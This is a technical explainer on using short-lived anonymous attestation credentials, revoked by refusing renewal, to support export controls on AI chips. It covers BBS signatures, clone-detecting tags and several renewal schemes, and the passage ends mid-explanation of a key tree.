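# Expiring attestation credentials for AI chips: revocation by refusing to renew

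## Attestation, anonymity and the problem of withdrawing a credential

An expiring attestation credential is a digital token, valid for a short fixed period, that a computer chip uses to prove it is genuine and in good standing. Such tokens could support export controls on AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. An exporter or regulator would keep issuing new tokens to chips that are where they should be and stop issuing them to chips that have gone missing. A missing chip would have no valid token once its last one expired, and nobody would have to announce the withdrawal.

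The token can also be anonymous, proving that its holder belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. Cryptographers developed most of the necessary techniques for personal computers and digital identity, and policy researchers have proposed related controls for AI chips. No published scheme for AI chips appears to combine them all, so any account of one has to extrapolate from neighbouring fields.

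### How a chip attests

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or configuration, which another party can check. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, describes the usual arrangement in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The manufacturer builds a unique pair of keys into the device. The private key stays inside and produces signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, a signed document that authenticates the public key. The device signs claims about itself and sends them with the certificate to a verifier, which compares the claims with a policy and passes or fails the device. This protects nothing if the verifier only records the results, so it must have something to grant or withhold.

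NVIDIA's Hopper generation of data-centre chips, which includes the H100, already works roughly like this. NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the design together from patents, presentations and their own experiments. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent identity key into fuses on each chip. According to the patents, only one security processor on the chip can read the key. The signed report lists the device's identity, measurements of its firmware (fingerprints of the code) and its current security settings. A verifier needs the report because the chip's own start-up check confirms only that NVIDIA signed the firmware, and an old version with a known security flaw also has a valid signature.

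The issuer grants and renews credentials, and could be a chip maker, an exporter, a regulator or a joint agency. A verifier is anyone who checks a credential, such as a cloud customer, an auditor or a treaty inspector. Krul and Ruj (2024), in *SoK*, describe the same division of roles in digital identity, where a business can accept a driving licence because it trusts the government that issued it, without contacting that government. In a scheme with anonymous credentials, the chip uses its long-lived built-in secret only as an enrolment key, which identifies it to the issuer when it obtains credentials.

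### Why an operator might hide which chip it is

Current practice involves identifying the individual chip. NVIDIA runs an online service that reports whether a device's identity certificate is still valid, and every request must include the certificate's identifier, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. Many customers would not object to this. The Trusted Computing Group describes cloud customers who want the serial number because it reassures them that their work is running on the machine they were promised.

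A fixed identifier makes all of a chip's proofs linkable. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, points out that if a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in personal computers, authenticated itself with its built-in key, anyone could link all of its user's transactions. In an AI data centre, verifiers who pooled their records could estimate how many chips an operator owns, notice when chips move, and work out which projects share them.

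In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect resistance to monitoring from companies with trade secrets and from governments and militaries, whose computing hardware is already a target for espionage. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government agencies and which was never widely used. They are mostly concerned with monitoring what a chip is computing. A serial number reveals much less, so the case for hiding it is weaker, though a military operator might reasonably refuse to let a foreign inspector count its chips.

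A crude way to make chips anonymous is to put the same secret key in every one. Camenisch explains that this fails because once someone extracts the key from a single chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer tell real chips from fakes. The first TPM design relied instead on a trusted intermediary, which knew every chip's built-in key and certified a new temporary key whenever a chip had to authenticate itself. The intermediary had to be always online yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline, and chips lost their anonymity if it shared its records with verifiers.

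In *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004) offered a better answer, which the TPM's designers adopted. The chip obtains a credential from an issuer, then proves to verifiers that it holds the credential without showing it. Nobody, including the issuer, can open such a proof to find out which chip produced it.

### Revoking a chip that nobody can name

An issuer usually withdraws a certificate early by publishing a signed list of withdrawn certificates, called a certificate revocation list, for verifiers to check. This method, known as explicit revocation, requires the verifier to have something to look up, and an anonymous chip doesn't provide a serial number.

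Direct anonymous attestation has a partial remedy: verifiers can blacklist a chip's secret once someone has extracted it and it has become public. For each secret on the list, the verifier computes the pseudonym that secret would have produced and compares it with the one it received. This works well against cloned chips, but not against a smuggled chip whose secret is still sealed inside, which is the most important case for export control. Even if the exporter knows the serial number of every missing chip, it can't turn those numbers into anything a verifier could match.

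Anonymous credentials can still be revoked explicitly. *Analysis of Revocation Strategies for Anonymous Idemix Credentials*, a study of IBM's anonymous credential system, describes how the holder extends its proof to show that the credential is not among the revoked ones. Some designs use an accumulator, a compact value that represents a whole set of credentials. The field is still developing. The specifications for the European Digital Identity Wallet single out four constructions, which belong to two families, and Kessler (2026) found that the literature had no common basis for comparing those families. These methods allow faster withdrawal, but they require heavier proofs and revocation data that someone has to keep current.

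In implicit revocation, the issuer gives each credential a short life and withdraws one by not renewing it when it expires, so no revocation list is needed.

### Where revocation by expiry comes from

Revoking a credential by refusing to renew it is an older idea than anonymous attestation. In the 1998 paper *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest gives the example of Alice, whose employer certifies her as staff and then fires her. The employer could put her certificate on a weekly list of revoked certificates, but Bob, who has to decide whether to let her in, bears the risk. If he guards a sensitive room, he may want evidence no more than a day old, which a weekly list cannot give him. Rivest's solution was for Bob to demand a recently issued certificate, which Alice could not get after being fired.

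Rivest also objected that a standard certificate is good until it expires unless the reader has heard otherwise, so the reader must always check. He preferred a rival standard, under which a certificate is "good until the expiration date. Period." The person who presents the evidence must then keep it fresh. *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”* (McDaniel and Rubin, 2001) examined his case against revocation lists, and the lists remained in use.

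Alice was named, but the hardware in *Cryptographic privacy protection in TCPA* (AARG!Anonymous, 2002) would be anonymous. This message, sent to a cryptography mailing list in August 2002, concerned the industry project that produced the TPM. It proposed that a chip show its permanent key to an issuer, which would then sign a second, short-term key in "blinded" form, without seeing it. The chip would show only the short-term key to everyone else. The issuer could refuse new certificates to any permanent key on its revocation list, but certificates it had already issued would still work. The message therefore concluded that certificates should be valid only for a limited time.

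The same message described a problem that expiry does not solve. Suppose an owner secretly extracts the key from his own chip and uses it to cheat. A verifier may notice odd behaviour, but nothing connects that behaviour to a permanent key, so the issuer does not know whose credential to stop renewing. Smuggled chips are easier to identify because the evidence tends to come from outside the protocol, such as from a customs seizure or a gap in an inventory, and it comes with a serial number.

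### What expiry gains and gives up

Expiring credentials make verification simpler, because the verifier needs only the date and the issuer's public key. Intel's attestation service can currently check NVIDIA chips with software on the customer's own premises, but Intel notes that this software still depends on NVIDIA's cloud service for certificate status. A verifier on a network with no outside connection cannot query that service, but it could check an expiring credential if it had a reliable clock. The chip, or the machine that hosts it, must still reach the issuer once per period.

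That period, usually called an epoch, is best kept the same for every chip. If each chip's credential started whenever it renewed, an unusual start time would help to identify the chip. The drawback of shared epochs is that a verifier can't demand anything fresher than a credential for the current epoch. The issuer therefore decides how fresh a credential must be, a decision Rivest wanted to give to Bob. Rivest also foresaw that an issuer might choose validity periods that are too long and leave the acceptor carrying the risk.

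Revocation by expiry does not take effect immediately. If epochs last seven days and the issuer decides on the first day to drop a chip, verifiers will keep accepting that chip for the rest of the week, because the issuer cannot call the credential back. A chip's exposure window is the time during which it should be revoked but can still show a valid credential. Expiry also burdens honest operators, because every good chip must be renewed each epoch, whereas a revocation list grows only with the number of bad chips. With 10,000 chips and weekly epochs, the issuer handles 520,000 renewals a year, perhaps to refuse a few dozen.

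### A credential and an operating licence

The credentials discussed so far expire and are checked by other people, but proposals for AI chips often involve an expiring licence to operate instead. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that others can check, from "operating licenses", under which a security module on the chip blocks it from working unless the maker or a regulator has renewed its licence key. A chip whose operating licence lapses stops computing or runs at reduced capacity, whereas a lapsed credential only prevents the chip from proving something.

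O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence of this sort that covers a set amount of computation and then runs out. The chip itself checks the provider's signature on the licence. The licence can also name a particular device, so that nobody can use it to unlock many chips. No outside verifier needs to read the licence, so anonymity towards verifiers is not an issue. This licence is different from an export licence, which is a government's legal permission to ship goods, although CNAS suggests that early operating licences could follow an export licence's terms.

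A lapsed credential matters only where someone asks to see one, so it does not constrain a smuggler who trains his own models on his own chips. An operating licence does constrain him, but it is enforced by hardware that he holds and can attack for as long as he likes. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of these security features do not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. He might get a refused chip computing again by disabling its licence check, but he could not forge next week's credential, because the issuer's signing key was never in the chip. To get one, he would need the secrets of another chip that is still in good standing.

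### One chip from export to refusal

Suppose an exporter ships 1,000 accelerators to a cloud operator abroad. The exporter also issues the chips' credentials, and its epochs run from Monday to Monday. Before shipping, it records each chip's serial number, the public half of the chip's enrolment key and the buyer's name.

In week 1 the operator installs the chips and enrols them. Each chip uses its enrolment key to sign a random number that the issuer has just sent, and adds an attestation report. The issuer confirms that the key is in its records and the firmware is up to date, then grants a credential for the week. On Wednesday a cloud customer asks for assurance, and one of the chips proves that it holds a credential for the current epoch. The customer checks the proof against the issuer's public key and the date, and learns that an approved chip is answering, but not which one. The chips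 renew the following Monday and every week after that.

On Tuesday of week 12, an employee sells forty of the chips to a reseller, who moves them to another country. Verifiers notice nothing, because the chips hold valid credentials for that week. The issuer has no reason yet to refuse renewal, so if the reseller connects the chips to the internet, they may well renew for weeks 13 and 14. Expiry gives the issuer a regular opportunity to refuse, but the issuer has to learn from another source that it should. On Thursday of week 14, an auditor checks the racks and finds forty serial numbers missing, and the issuer flags the matching enrolment keys. The chips can still present their current credentials through Sunday, but the issuer refuses to renew them on Monday of week 15.

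The exposure window lasted 20 days, 16 before detection and four waiting for the credentials to expire, so a shorter epoch alone would have shortened it by at most four days. A verifier who checks one of the forty chips in week 15 learns only that it cannot produce a proof for the current week. The verifier doesn't consult a list or learn the chip's serial number. The chips still run at full speed unless the exporter also tied them to an operating licence. Without such a licence, refusing to renew the credentials hurts the new owner only if they need customers, auditors or inspectors to trust the hardware.

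## How an expiring anonymous credential works

A chip has to obtain its credential from an issuer who can identify it, then show the credential to verifiers without letting them identify it. BBS signatures, which Boneh, Boyen and Shacham described in 2004 and which carry their initials, can support both steps. One BBS signature covers several values, and its holder can reveal some of them, hide the others and still prove that the issuer signed them all. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) is a draft internet specification of the general method. Nobody appears to have published a version for AI chips, so the choice of values to sign is an adaptation of that method.

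### The arithmetic

BBS signatures use points on an elliptic curve, which anyone can add together or multiply by a whole number. Multiplying a point P by a large whole number n is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find n from P and n·P on an ordinary computer, so a device can publish n·P and keep n secret. The whole numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at twelve, which makes division possible too.

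The scheme also needs a pairing, a function h that combines two points and multiplies the numbers in front of them:

h(a·P, b·Q) = h(P, Q)^(a·b)

Suppose the issuer has a secret number k and has published k·G, where G is a standard point. Anyone can then use a pairing to check whether one point is k times another without learning k.

| Symbol | Meaning | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| x | The chip's secret | Chip |
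| s | A random number that masks x | Chip |
| c | The chip's class (model or export category), as a number | Everyone |
| e | The epoch number | Everyone |
| k | The issuer's signing key | Issuer |
| K | The issuer's public key, k·G | Everyone |
| G, P, Q, H₀ to H₃ | Fixed public points | Everyone |
| u | A number that goes with one signature (Looker and colleagues call it e) | Issuer and chip |
| A | The signature, which is useless without u | Issuer and chip |

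### Issuing the credential

The chip generates x and s and computes a commitment:

C = s·H₀ + x·H₁

The commitment fixes x without revealing it. For any x, some value of s gives the same C, so the issuer cannot work out x from C. The chip cannot switch to another x later without undoing a multiplication.

The issuer sends a random number. The chip uses its enrolment key to sign that number together with C, and adds a proof that C consists only of multiples of H₀ and H₁. If the chip is in good standing, the issuer adds the class and the epoch to C and signs the total:

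B = P + C + c·H₂ + e·H₃

A = B / (k + u)

The issuer returns A and u. The chip can confirm that they are correct by checking that h(A, K + u·G) = h(B, G). (The full specification puts one more public term into B, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The issuer has now signed x without seeing it, which cryptographers call blind issuance. *Traceable mixnets* (2023) gives the equations for this step in BBS+, a later variant of BBS in which the signer adds its own random number. Plain BBS has no such number, so s becomes another hidden value that the issuer signs. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) is a draft specification for blind issuance in plain BBS.

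Without the proof about C, the chip could secretly add 10·H₃ to its commitment. The issuer would then unknowingly sign epoch e + 10, giving the chip a credential for ten weeks ahead that the issuer could no longer withhold.

### Showing the credential

When a cloud customer asks for assurance, the customer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip can't reply with A itself, because the issuer has seen A and because two customers could compare notes. It picks two new random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and disguises the signature:

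A′ = r₁·r₂·A

D = r₂·B

B′ = r₁·D − u·A′

The disguise leaves one relation intact. Since A is B divided by k + u, B equals k·A + u·A. Substituting this into the last line cancels the terms in u and leaves B′ = k·A′. The customer can check this with the issuer's public key by confirming that h(A′, K) = h(B′, G).

That check alone isn't enough, since anyone who had recorded an earlier A′ and B′ could multiply both by the same number and pass. The chip must also prove that it holds numbers that satisfy two equations:

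B′ = r₁·D − u·A′

P + c·H₂ + e·H₃ = (1/r₂)·D − s·H₀ − x·H₁

The customer can compute the left side of each equation and has all the points on the right. Only the chip has the numbers r₁, u, 1/r₂, s and x. The second equation enforces expiry because the customer sets e to the current epoch, and a chip with last week's signature has no numbers that make the equation balance.

The chip proves this in zero knowledge, so the customer can check the claim without learning the numbers. In a simpler case, a device proves that it holds x, where Y = x·G. It picks a random mask m and computes M = m·G. It hashes M, Y and the customer's random number to get a number q, then sends M and z = m + q·x. The customer checks that z·G = M + q·Y. A device without x could not find the right z, because it could not predict q, and the mask keeps z from revealing x. The BBS proof works the same way for five numbers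 at once.

The customer's random number goes into the hash, so nobody can record a proof and replay it later. Looker and colleagues provide a field for this purpose, the presentation header, which can hold any information that should be tied to a particular proof.

Even an issuer who kept a copy of every signature cannot identify the chip from the proof. For any signature in the same class and epoch, some choice of r₁ and r₂ would have produced the same three points, so more computing power would not help the issuer tell which signature was used. Looker and colleagues note that this privacy would survive a quantum computer. Such a computer could, however, recover k from K and forge credentials.

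On the curve the draft specifies, a point takes 48 bytes and a number takes 32 bytes. The signature is one point and one number, so it takes 80 bytes. This proof has three points and six numbers, so it takes 336 bytes.

BBS went into use with an incomplete security argument, because the original paper contained no proof for the signature on its own. According to *On Cryptographic Mechanisms for the Selective Disclosure of Verifiable Credentials* (2024), Stefano Tessaro and Chenzhi Zhu supplied one in 2023, assuming that a problem called q-strong Diffie-Hellman is hard. *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (2026) describes their proof as "non-tight", meaning that forging a signature could be somewhat easier than solving the underlying problem. The 2026 paper gives a tight proof for the most common use of BBS, including the version in the draft specification, and shows that a more general tight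 proof is impossible. In June 2026 the IETF, the main internet standards body, still listed the specification as a draft, at revision 10.

### Keeping the secret in the hardware

A credential consists of the numbers x, s, u and A, plus the public class and epoch. If ordinary software on the host computer stored them, the reseller with forty refused chips could copy the numbers from one good chip to all forty, and every one would pass. The chip must therefore generate x inside its security processor, use it only there and never release it. The issuer can't see this happen, so it relies on the attestation report, which shows that the chip runs firmware written to do this.

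The chip's enrolment key has to sign C as well as the issuer's random number. Otherwise the reseller could have a good chip sign the random number, then submit a refused chip's commitment with that signature. The issuer would believe it was serving the good chip, but the refused chip would hold the secret behind the new credential.

A security processor built for ordinary signatures may not be able to do BBS arithmetic. Bormann (2026) has drafted a credential format with an option for such processors. The issuer includes the device's ECDSA P-256 public key (a common type) among the values it signs, which ties the credential to a device that can make ordinary signatures. Whether the keys in current AI chips would work with this option is an open question.

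Sealing x in the hardware stops anyone from copying it, but a chip that has been refused renewal could still forward a customer's random number to a chip with a valid credential in another building and pass back the answer. A cloud customer can defeat this if the valid chip puts a newly generated encryption key into the presentation header. The customer encrypts its work to that key, so only the chip that made the proof can read it. An inspector who only wants to know what is in the rack has no work to encrypt, so they would have to cut the rack's outside connections during the check.

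### A tag that exposes copies

Hardware protection can fail. If someone extracts x from one genuine chip in a laboratory, a thousand counterfeit devices could use it, and their unlinkable proofs would look like those of a thousand genuine chips. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) addressed the same problem for road sensors and game licences. Its scheme attaches a serial number to each proof and computes that number with a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same secret and input. The outputs look random to anyone without the secret.

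A chip could use their function to make a tag for each epoch. Let n be a hash of the epoch number and the verifier's name. The tag is

T = Q / (x + n)

The chip has to prove that it used the x in its credential. Rearranging the formula gives x·T = Q − n·T. The verifier can compute the right-hand side, and x is already among the hidden numbers, so the chip just has to prove one more equation. The tag adds one 48-byte point to the proof.

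A chip that answers the same verifier twice in one week produces the same tag both times. The following week, n changes and so does the tag, and the verifier cannot match the new tag to the old one. Two verifiers with different names also get different tags from the same chip and cannot match them.

An inspector visits a site whose operator claims to have 1,000 chips. She challenges every machine at the same time and compares the tags. If forty of the machines use copies of one secret, she sees one tag forty times and only 961 different tags in all. She can repeat the count a week later, but she can't tell which of the new tags belong to chips she has already counted.

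An honest chip repeats its tag whenever the same customer asks again that week, so a repeated tag is not suspicious in itself. Camenisch and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each device a fixed number of serial numbers per period. The function takes a counter as well as the period, and the device proves that the counter is below the limit without revealing the counter. Copies that together exceed the limit must repeat a serial number, which an honest device never does.

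Their scheme can also identify the culprit. Each proof carries a second value:

E = Y + R·F

Each proof includes a value E = Y + R·F, where Y is the device's public identity, R is a random number from the verifier, and F is another output of the pseudorandom function. The E and R from a single proof are consistent with any Y. If a copy reuses the serial number, the verifiers have a second pair, E′ and R′, with the same Y and F. They can then calculate F = (E − E′)/(R − R′) and then Y = E − R·F. The issuer would then know whose credential to stop renewing, which was impossible under the 2002 mailing-list proposal.

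An honest chip that crashed and lost its counter would expose itself in the same way, so Camenisch and colleagues offer a variant that tolerates a set number of such glitches. They also warn that a device can lose its anonymity if it uses the same period number twice, perhaps because somebody has tampered with its clock. A chip that takes the period number e from its signed credential does not need a clock to determine it.

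A device performs 35 of the scheme's computationally intensive operations to show a serial number, or 13 if it may show only one per period. The earlier design that the scheme improves on needed 1,417 at the lowest security setting the paper describes as reasonable. Devices enrol once and can then authenticate in every later period, so the scheme limits how often a device can authenticate but does not make it renew. The expiry comes from including the epoch number in what the issuer signs.

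For tags to work, the issuer must accept only one secret x per chip per epoch, since a chip with two secrets would have two tags and count as two chips. The issuer must also not learn x, or it could compute every chip's tags and work out which chips each verifier had checked. Blind issuance is needed mainly to keep x from the issuer, because without tags the disguised signature would keep the chip anonymous even if the issuer knew x.

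Part of this is already being standardised. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) specifies pseudonyms that a holder derives from a hidden secret and a "context", which the verifier can choose. Verifiers that use different contexts cannot link a holder's pseudonyms, even if they collude. If the context combined the verifier's name with the epoch number, the pseudonym would serve as a per-epoch tag. The secret is the sum of a number from the holder and one from the issuer, so two dishonest holders can't arrange to share a secret.

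Including the verifier's name in the tag lets copies go unnoticed if each one deals with a different customer. Customers could agree on a common name and pool their tags, which would catch more copies but would also let them follow each chip's dealings for the week. Tags also give up some of the protection against future quantum computers, because a machine that could undo multiplication could recover x from a single recorded tag and compute all the others made with that x. If the chip generated a new x every epoch, a recovered x would expose only that epoch's tags.

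### Where to put the expiry

In the design described so far, the issuer writes the epoch number into the credential. It could instead change its signing key every epoch, or issue a batch of single-use tokens.

| | Signed epoch number | New key each epoch | Single-use tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a verifier needs | A lasting public key and the date | The public key for this epoch | The public key for this epoch and a list of spent tokens |
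| Issuer's signatures per chip, per epoch | One | One | One for each expected check |
| What a thief with the signing key can forge | Credentials for any epoch | Credentials for that epoch | Tokens for that epoch |

If the issuer's signing key changes every week, the credential needs no date, because last week's signature fails against this week's key. Weekly changes also limit the damage from a stolen key, provided the issuer generates each key separately and erases the old ones. However, verifiers need a trustworthy copy of the new public key every week. An inspector on an isolated network could carry 52 public keys, enough for a year, but the issuer would then have to generate all 52 private keys in advance and guard them, which would remove much of the protection against theft. Chips and verifiers must also be able to confirm that everyone has the same key, because the issuer could otherwise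 make a chip identifiable by giving it a unique key.

Privacy Pass, a system for anonymous authentication on the web, uses single-use tokens. A chip would generate a batch of random numbers, have the issuer sign each one blind, and use one at every check. This avoids the BBS proof and needs no tags, but it requires many more signatures. A chip that faces twenty checks a day needs 140 tokens a week, so 10,000 chips would need 1.4 million signatures a week instead of 10,000. A chip that runs out can't pass a check until it gets more. Verifiers must also keep a list of the tokens they have accepted, and share it if each token should work only once across all verifiers.

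Tokens are also easy to transfer, so an operator could give a good chip's unused tokens to a chip that has been refused new ones. The short-term keys in the 2002 mailing-list proposal would prevent this, as long as the private keys stayed in the hardware.

The signed epoch number seems the best starting point for AI chips. It suits verifiers who are rarely online and allows any number of checks. Its weakness is that the issuer's one long-lived key becomes extremely valuable to a thief.

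### A lasting credential with an expiring part

*Differential Trust* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces that weakness by giving the issuer a long-term key and an epoch key, and requiring both for a valid credential. The scheme is designed for blockchains in which many issuers vouch for a user and some issuers count for more than others. The paper doesn't discuss export control, but the way it handles epochs would carry over to chips.

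The scheme uses Pointcheval-Sanders signatures, which, like BBS, rely on pairings. In the simplified form that Li and colleagues use to introduce the idea, the signature on a value v is

S = (a + b·v)·W + f·z·W

W is a point specific to the user, a and b are the issuer's lasting secrets, f is a number that anyone can compute from the epoch and the context, and z is the epoch key. At the start of each epoch, the issuer erases the old z, picks a new one and computes a new f·z·W for every user with a valid lasting credential. The user adds this to the part they already have, without proving anything again or sending a message. An issuer could refuse to renew a chip's credential by leaving the chip out of the weekly computation.

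Verifiers can also set a minimum total weight for the issuers of a user's credentials. The user combines credentials from several issuers into one and proves that the issuers' weights add up to at least the minimum. For chips, a verifier might give a government agency's credential more weight than a manufacturer's, and set the minimum higher than any single issuer's weight.

Li and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot forge a credential for one epoch, even with the keys for other epochs. They also prove that verifiers cannot tell users apart and that issuers do not learn the hidden values they sign. The proof against forgery depends on a new assumption, which other cryptographers have had little time to test. Li and colleagues justify it in an idealised model where attackers can use only the standard operations on points. The proof does not cover an epoch whose own key leaks. If a week's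 z leaked, a refused chip could combine it with the lasting part of its credential to compute its own renewal.

In tests on an Intel laptop processor, first-time issuance took 2.74 milliseconds of computation for the user and 4.55 for the issuer. Showing a credential combined from 128 issuers took 10.68 milliseconds, and the user sends 800 bytes however many issuers contribute. The obvious alternative is to give each issuer one key per unit of weight. With a total weight of 256, that method took 16.1 milliseconds per showing. The new scheme took 7.0 milliseconds when 64 issuers shared the weight, but 17.3 when 256 issuers had a weight of one each.

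Computing one user's new epoch part took 0.13 milliseconds. At that speed, a single laptop could renew 10,000 chips in 1.3 seconds and a million in a little over two minutes, so the issuer's computing time is no obstacle to weekly or even daily epochs. The security processor on an AI chip would probably be slower than a laptop at its own share of the work, but Li and colleagues did not test one. Renewal is fast partly because the issuer needs nothing from the chip, so an issuer that wanted to recheck the chip's firmware before renewing would have to add that step.

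## Ways to renew a credential

In the forty-chip example, every chip proves itself to the exporter again each Monday. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the issuer renews its users without hearing from them at all. Several other methods exist, and they differ mainly in who has to send what and in how the cost grows with the number of chips. The costs below assume the 80-byte signature of the BBS draft. Where scale matters, they also assume 4,194,304 chips, of which the issuer has revoked 10,000. (The total is 2²², which suits the binary trees that some of the methods use.)

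### Issuing a new credential every epoch

The issuer can run the whole issuing protocol again. The chip sends a new commitment C and an attestation report, and the issuer returns a new A and u. This requires the chip to reach the issuer over a two-way connection once per epoch.

Repeating enrolment at each renewal lets the issuer check the chip's firmware again and lets the chip generate a new secret x. A chip that has spent months in a warehouse needs no special treatment, because it enrols the same way a new chip does.

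This method requires one live exchange with each good chip every epoch, or about 4.2 million exchanges per epoch for the large fleet. Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente (2010), in *Solving Revocation with Efficient Update of Anonymous Credentials*, argue that this puts a heavy burden on the issuer's bandwidth, computers and availability. They point out that governments typically issue electronic identity cards in secure premises and not over the internet, partly to protect the signing key. An issuer that handles renewals all week has to keep its signing key accessible to a server that strangers can contact.

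### Changing only the epoch number

The same paper offers a way round this. The chip takes part only in the first half of the issuing protocol, when it sends C. Everything after that is the issuer's own arithmetic, so an issuer that has kept C can repeat the second half whenever it likes. For the next epoch it picks a new random number u₂ and computes

A₂ = (P + C + c·H₂ + (e + 1)·H₃) / (k + u₂)

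The issuer posts A₂ and u₂ on a public web page. The chip downloads them to replace A and u, and keeps its s and x. Nobody else can use the posted values, because only the chip has s and x. To revoke a chip, the issuer stops posting new values for it.

The sum in brackets grows by exactly one H₃ each week, so in plain BBS the issuer can renew a credential with one addition and one division by a number. The issuer needs a new u₂ because if it reused u, the chip could subtract last week's A from this week's and get H₃ / (k + u). The chip could then make each later credential itself by adding that point again. Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente use a close relative of BBS with an additional random number, so their update contains three values instead of two. They prove that a user learns nothing from the updates beyond the signatures the issuer meant to give.

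The chip still needs to receive an update every epoch, but it does not have to contact the issuer, and verifiers do no extra work. The issuer can compute the updates on a machine with no network connection and carry them to a web server, which keeps the signing key away from the internet. A chip can also miss any number of updates, since the latest one works with the original s and x.

The issuer can change other values in the same step. Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente give the example of a driving licence that still proves its owner's age after a court has suspended it for speeding. A chip's credential could likewise carry one value for "genuine hardware" and another for "at its licensed site". The issuer could then withdraw the second and keep renewing the first.

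The page needs one entry for every good chip. For 10,000 chips it would be 800 kilobytes, which is trivial. For the large fleet it would be 335 megabytes, although each chip needs only its own 80 bytes. The paper describes the method as unsuitable for very short epochs, such as an hour, because the issuer has to redo the whole page every epoch.

Not every anonymous credential allows such updates. In the design by Stefan Brands that underlies Microsoft's U-Prove, the user has to compute a hash for every new signature, so the issuer can't produce one alone. The user could prepare a batch of half-finished signatures, and the issuer could complete one per epoch. But that would fix all the signed values at the start, so the issuer could never move a chip to another export class.

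### Publishing one hash value per chip

Another method takes less computation because it needs no new signatures. The cryptographer Silvio Micali patented it as a replacement for revocation lists in *Certificate revocation system* (1997). The authority publishes a short string that proves one particular certificate is still valid. *Key Revocation with Interval Cover Families*, by Blömer and May, explains how the string works.

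One way to renew a credential uses a one-way function f, such as a hash, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Suppose a chip's certificate lasts 52 weeks. The issuer picks a random number w, applies f to it 52 times and writes the result, y, into the certificate. In week 1 it publishes the value it had after 51 applications, in week 2 the value after 50, and so on back to w. A verifier in week 12 takes that week's value, applies f twelve times and checks that the result is y. Someone who has the value for week 12 can't work out the value for week 13, because that would mean reversing f. To revoke the chip, the issuer stops publishing its values.

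With a common 256-bit hash, each value takes 32 bytes, so the large fleet needs 134 megabytes per epoch. Either the chip or the verifier can download the chip's value from any public directory. The directory's owner needs no special trust, because he can withhold a value but can't forge one. Missing a week does no harm here either, since the latest value is enough.

The method is not anonymous as it stands, because every certificate contains a different y, which the verifier must see to do the check. Even if the certificate were hidden, verifiers who shared the values they received could match week 12's to week 11's, because the first hashes to the second. In principle, a chip could prove in zero knowledge that it holds a value leading to some y that the issuer signed. But it would have to prove every step of a hash computation, and ordinary hash functions lack the simple algebra that keeps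 the BBS proof to 336 bytes. Hash chains are better suited to operators who don't mind showing a serial number, such as the cloud customers the Trusted Computing Group describes.

### Unlocking credentials issued in advance

Connected cars gave engineers a reason to avoid two-way contact altogether, because a car may rarely have a connection to the certificate issuer. Such a car broadcasts safety messages to nearby vehicles and signs them with certificates that don't name it. In their slides for *Binary Hash Tree based Certificate Access Management for Connected Vehicles (BCAM)*, Kumar, Petit and Whyte write that a lifetime supply of certificates would remove the need for a connection, but a hacked car could then go on using its supply for years. Even the existing model, they write, provided three years' worth at a time.

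An issuer can give a car all its certificates at the start, in encrypted batches, and broadcast the keys later. Each key unlocks one batch shortly before the certificates in it become valid. The issuer revokes a car by making sure it can't obtain the next key.

Broadcasting a separate key for every car would take as much data as Micali's method, so Kumar and his co-authors compress the keys with a binary hash tree. In an example with eight cars, numbered 0 to 7, the issuer chooses a random value for the top of the tree each period. It hashes that value in two different ways to get the two values below it, and repeats this for two more levels to get eight values, one for each car to use as its key for that period. Anyone who knows a value in the tree can compute every value below it, but none above or beside it.

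While no car is revoked, the issuer broadcasts just the top value, and all eight cars compute their keys from it. On the second day in the slides' example, the issuer revokes cars 2, 4 and 5. It now has to broadcast three values: one for cars 0 and 1, one for car 3, and one for cars 6 and 7. The revoked cars can't compute their keys from any of these.

A chip maker could copy this design by issuing 260 weekly credentials, enough for five years, when it enrolls a chip. Together they would take up about 21 kilobytes, and the maker would encrypt each one under that chip's key for that week. After enrollment the chip would never have to send the issuer anything, so it could work at a military site that lets data in but not out, or at a site where someone brings in the week's keys by hand.

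The drawback is that the issuer sees the firmware only once, on the first day, and can't change the chip's class later without enrolling the chip again. The issuer must also guard the secrets behind 260 weeks of keys, because a thief who got them could unlock the remaining credentials of every chip that the issuer had refused.

### One public update for every good chip

Locked credentials eventually run out. *Identity-based Encryption with Efficient Revocation* (Boldyreva, Goyal and Kumar, 2008) uses a similar tree in an encryption scheme that avoids this problem, because each user's long-term key works with every new update. In identity-based encryption, a sender can use the recipient's name or email address as the public key, and a central authority gives the recipient the matching private key. Previously, the authority revoked users by sending everyone else a new private key each period.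 According to *Revocable Identity-Based Encryption Revisited* (2013), those keys had to be sent over secure channels, and the authority's work grew in proportion to the number of users.

Boldyreva and colleagues split the private key into a long-term part, which the user keeps, and a public update, which the authority broadcasts each period. As Emura explains in *Revocable Identity-Based Encryption*, a user in good standing combines the two into a key for that period, and the broadcast needs no secure channel. A revoked user can also read the broadcast, but cannot combine it with his long-term part to make the key.

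A tree of eight chips shows why. The chips are numbered 0 to 7 in binary, and each branch point, or node, takes its name from the digits that lead to it from the top. Chip 3 is 011, so its path runs from the top through nodes 0 and 01 to its leaf, 011. At enrolment, each chip receives a long-term key for every node on its path.

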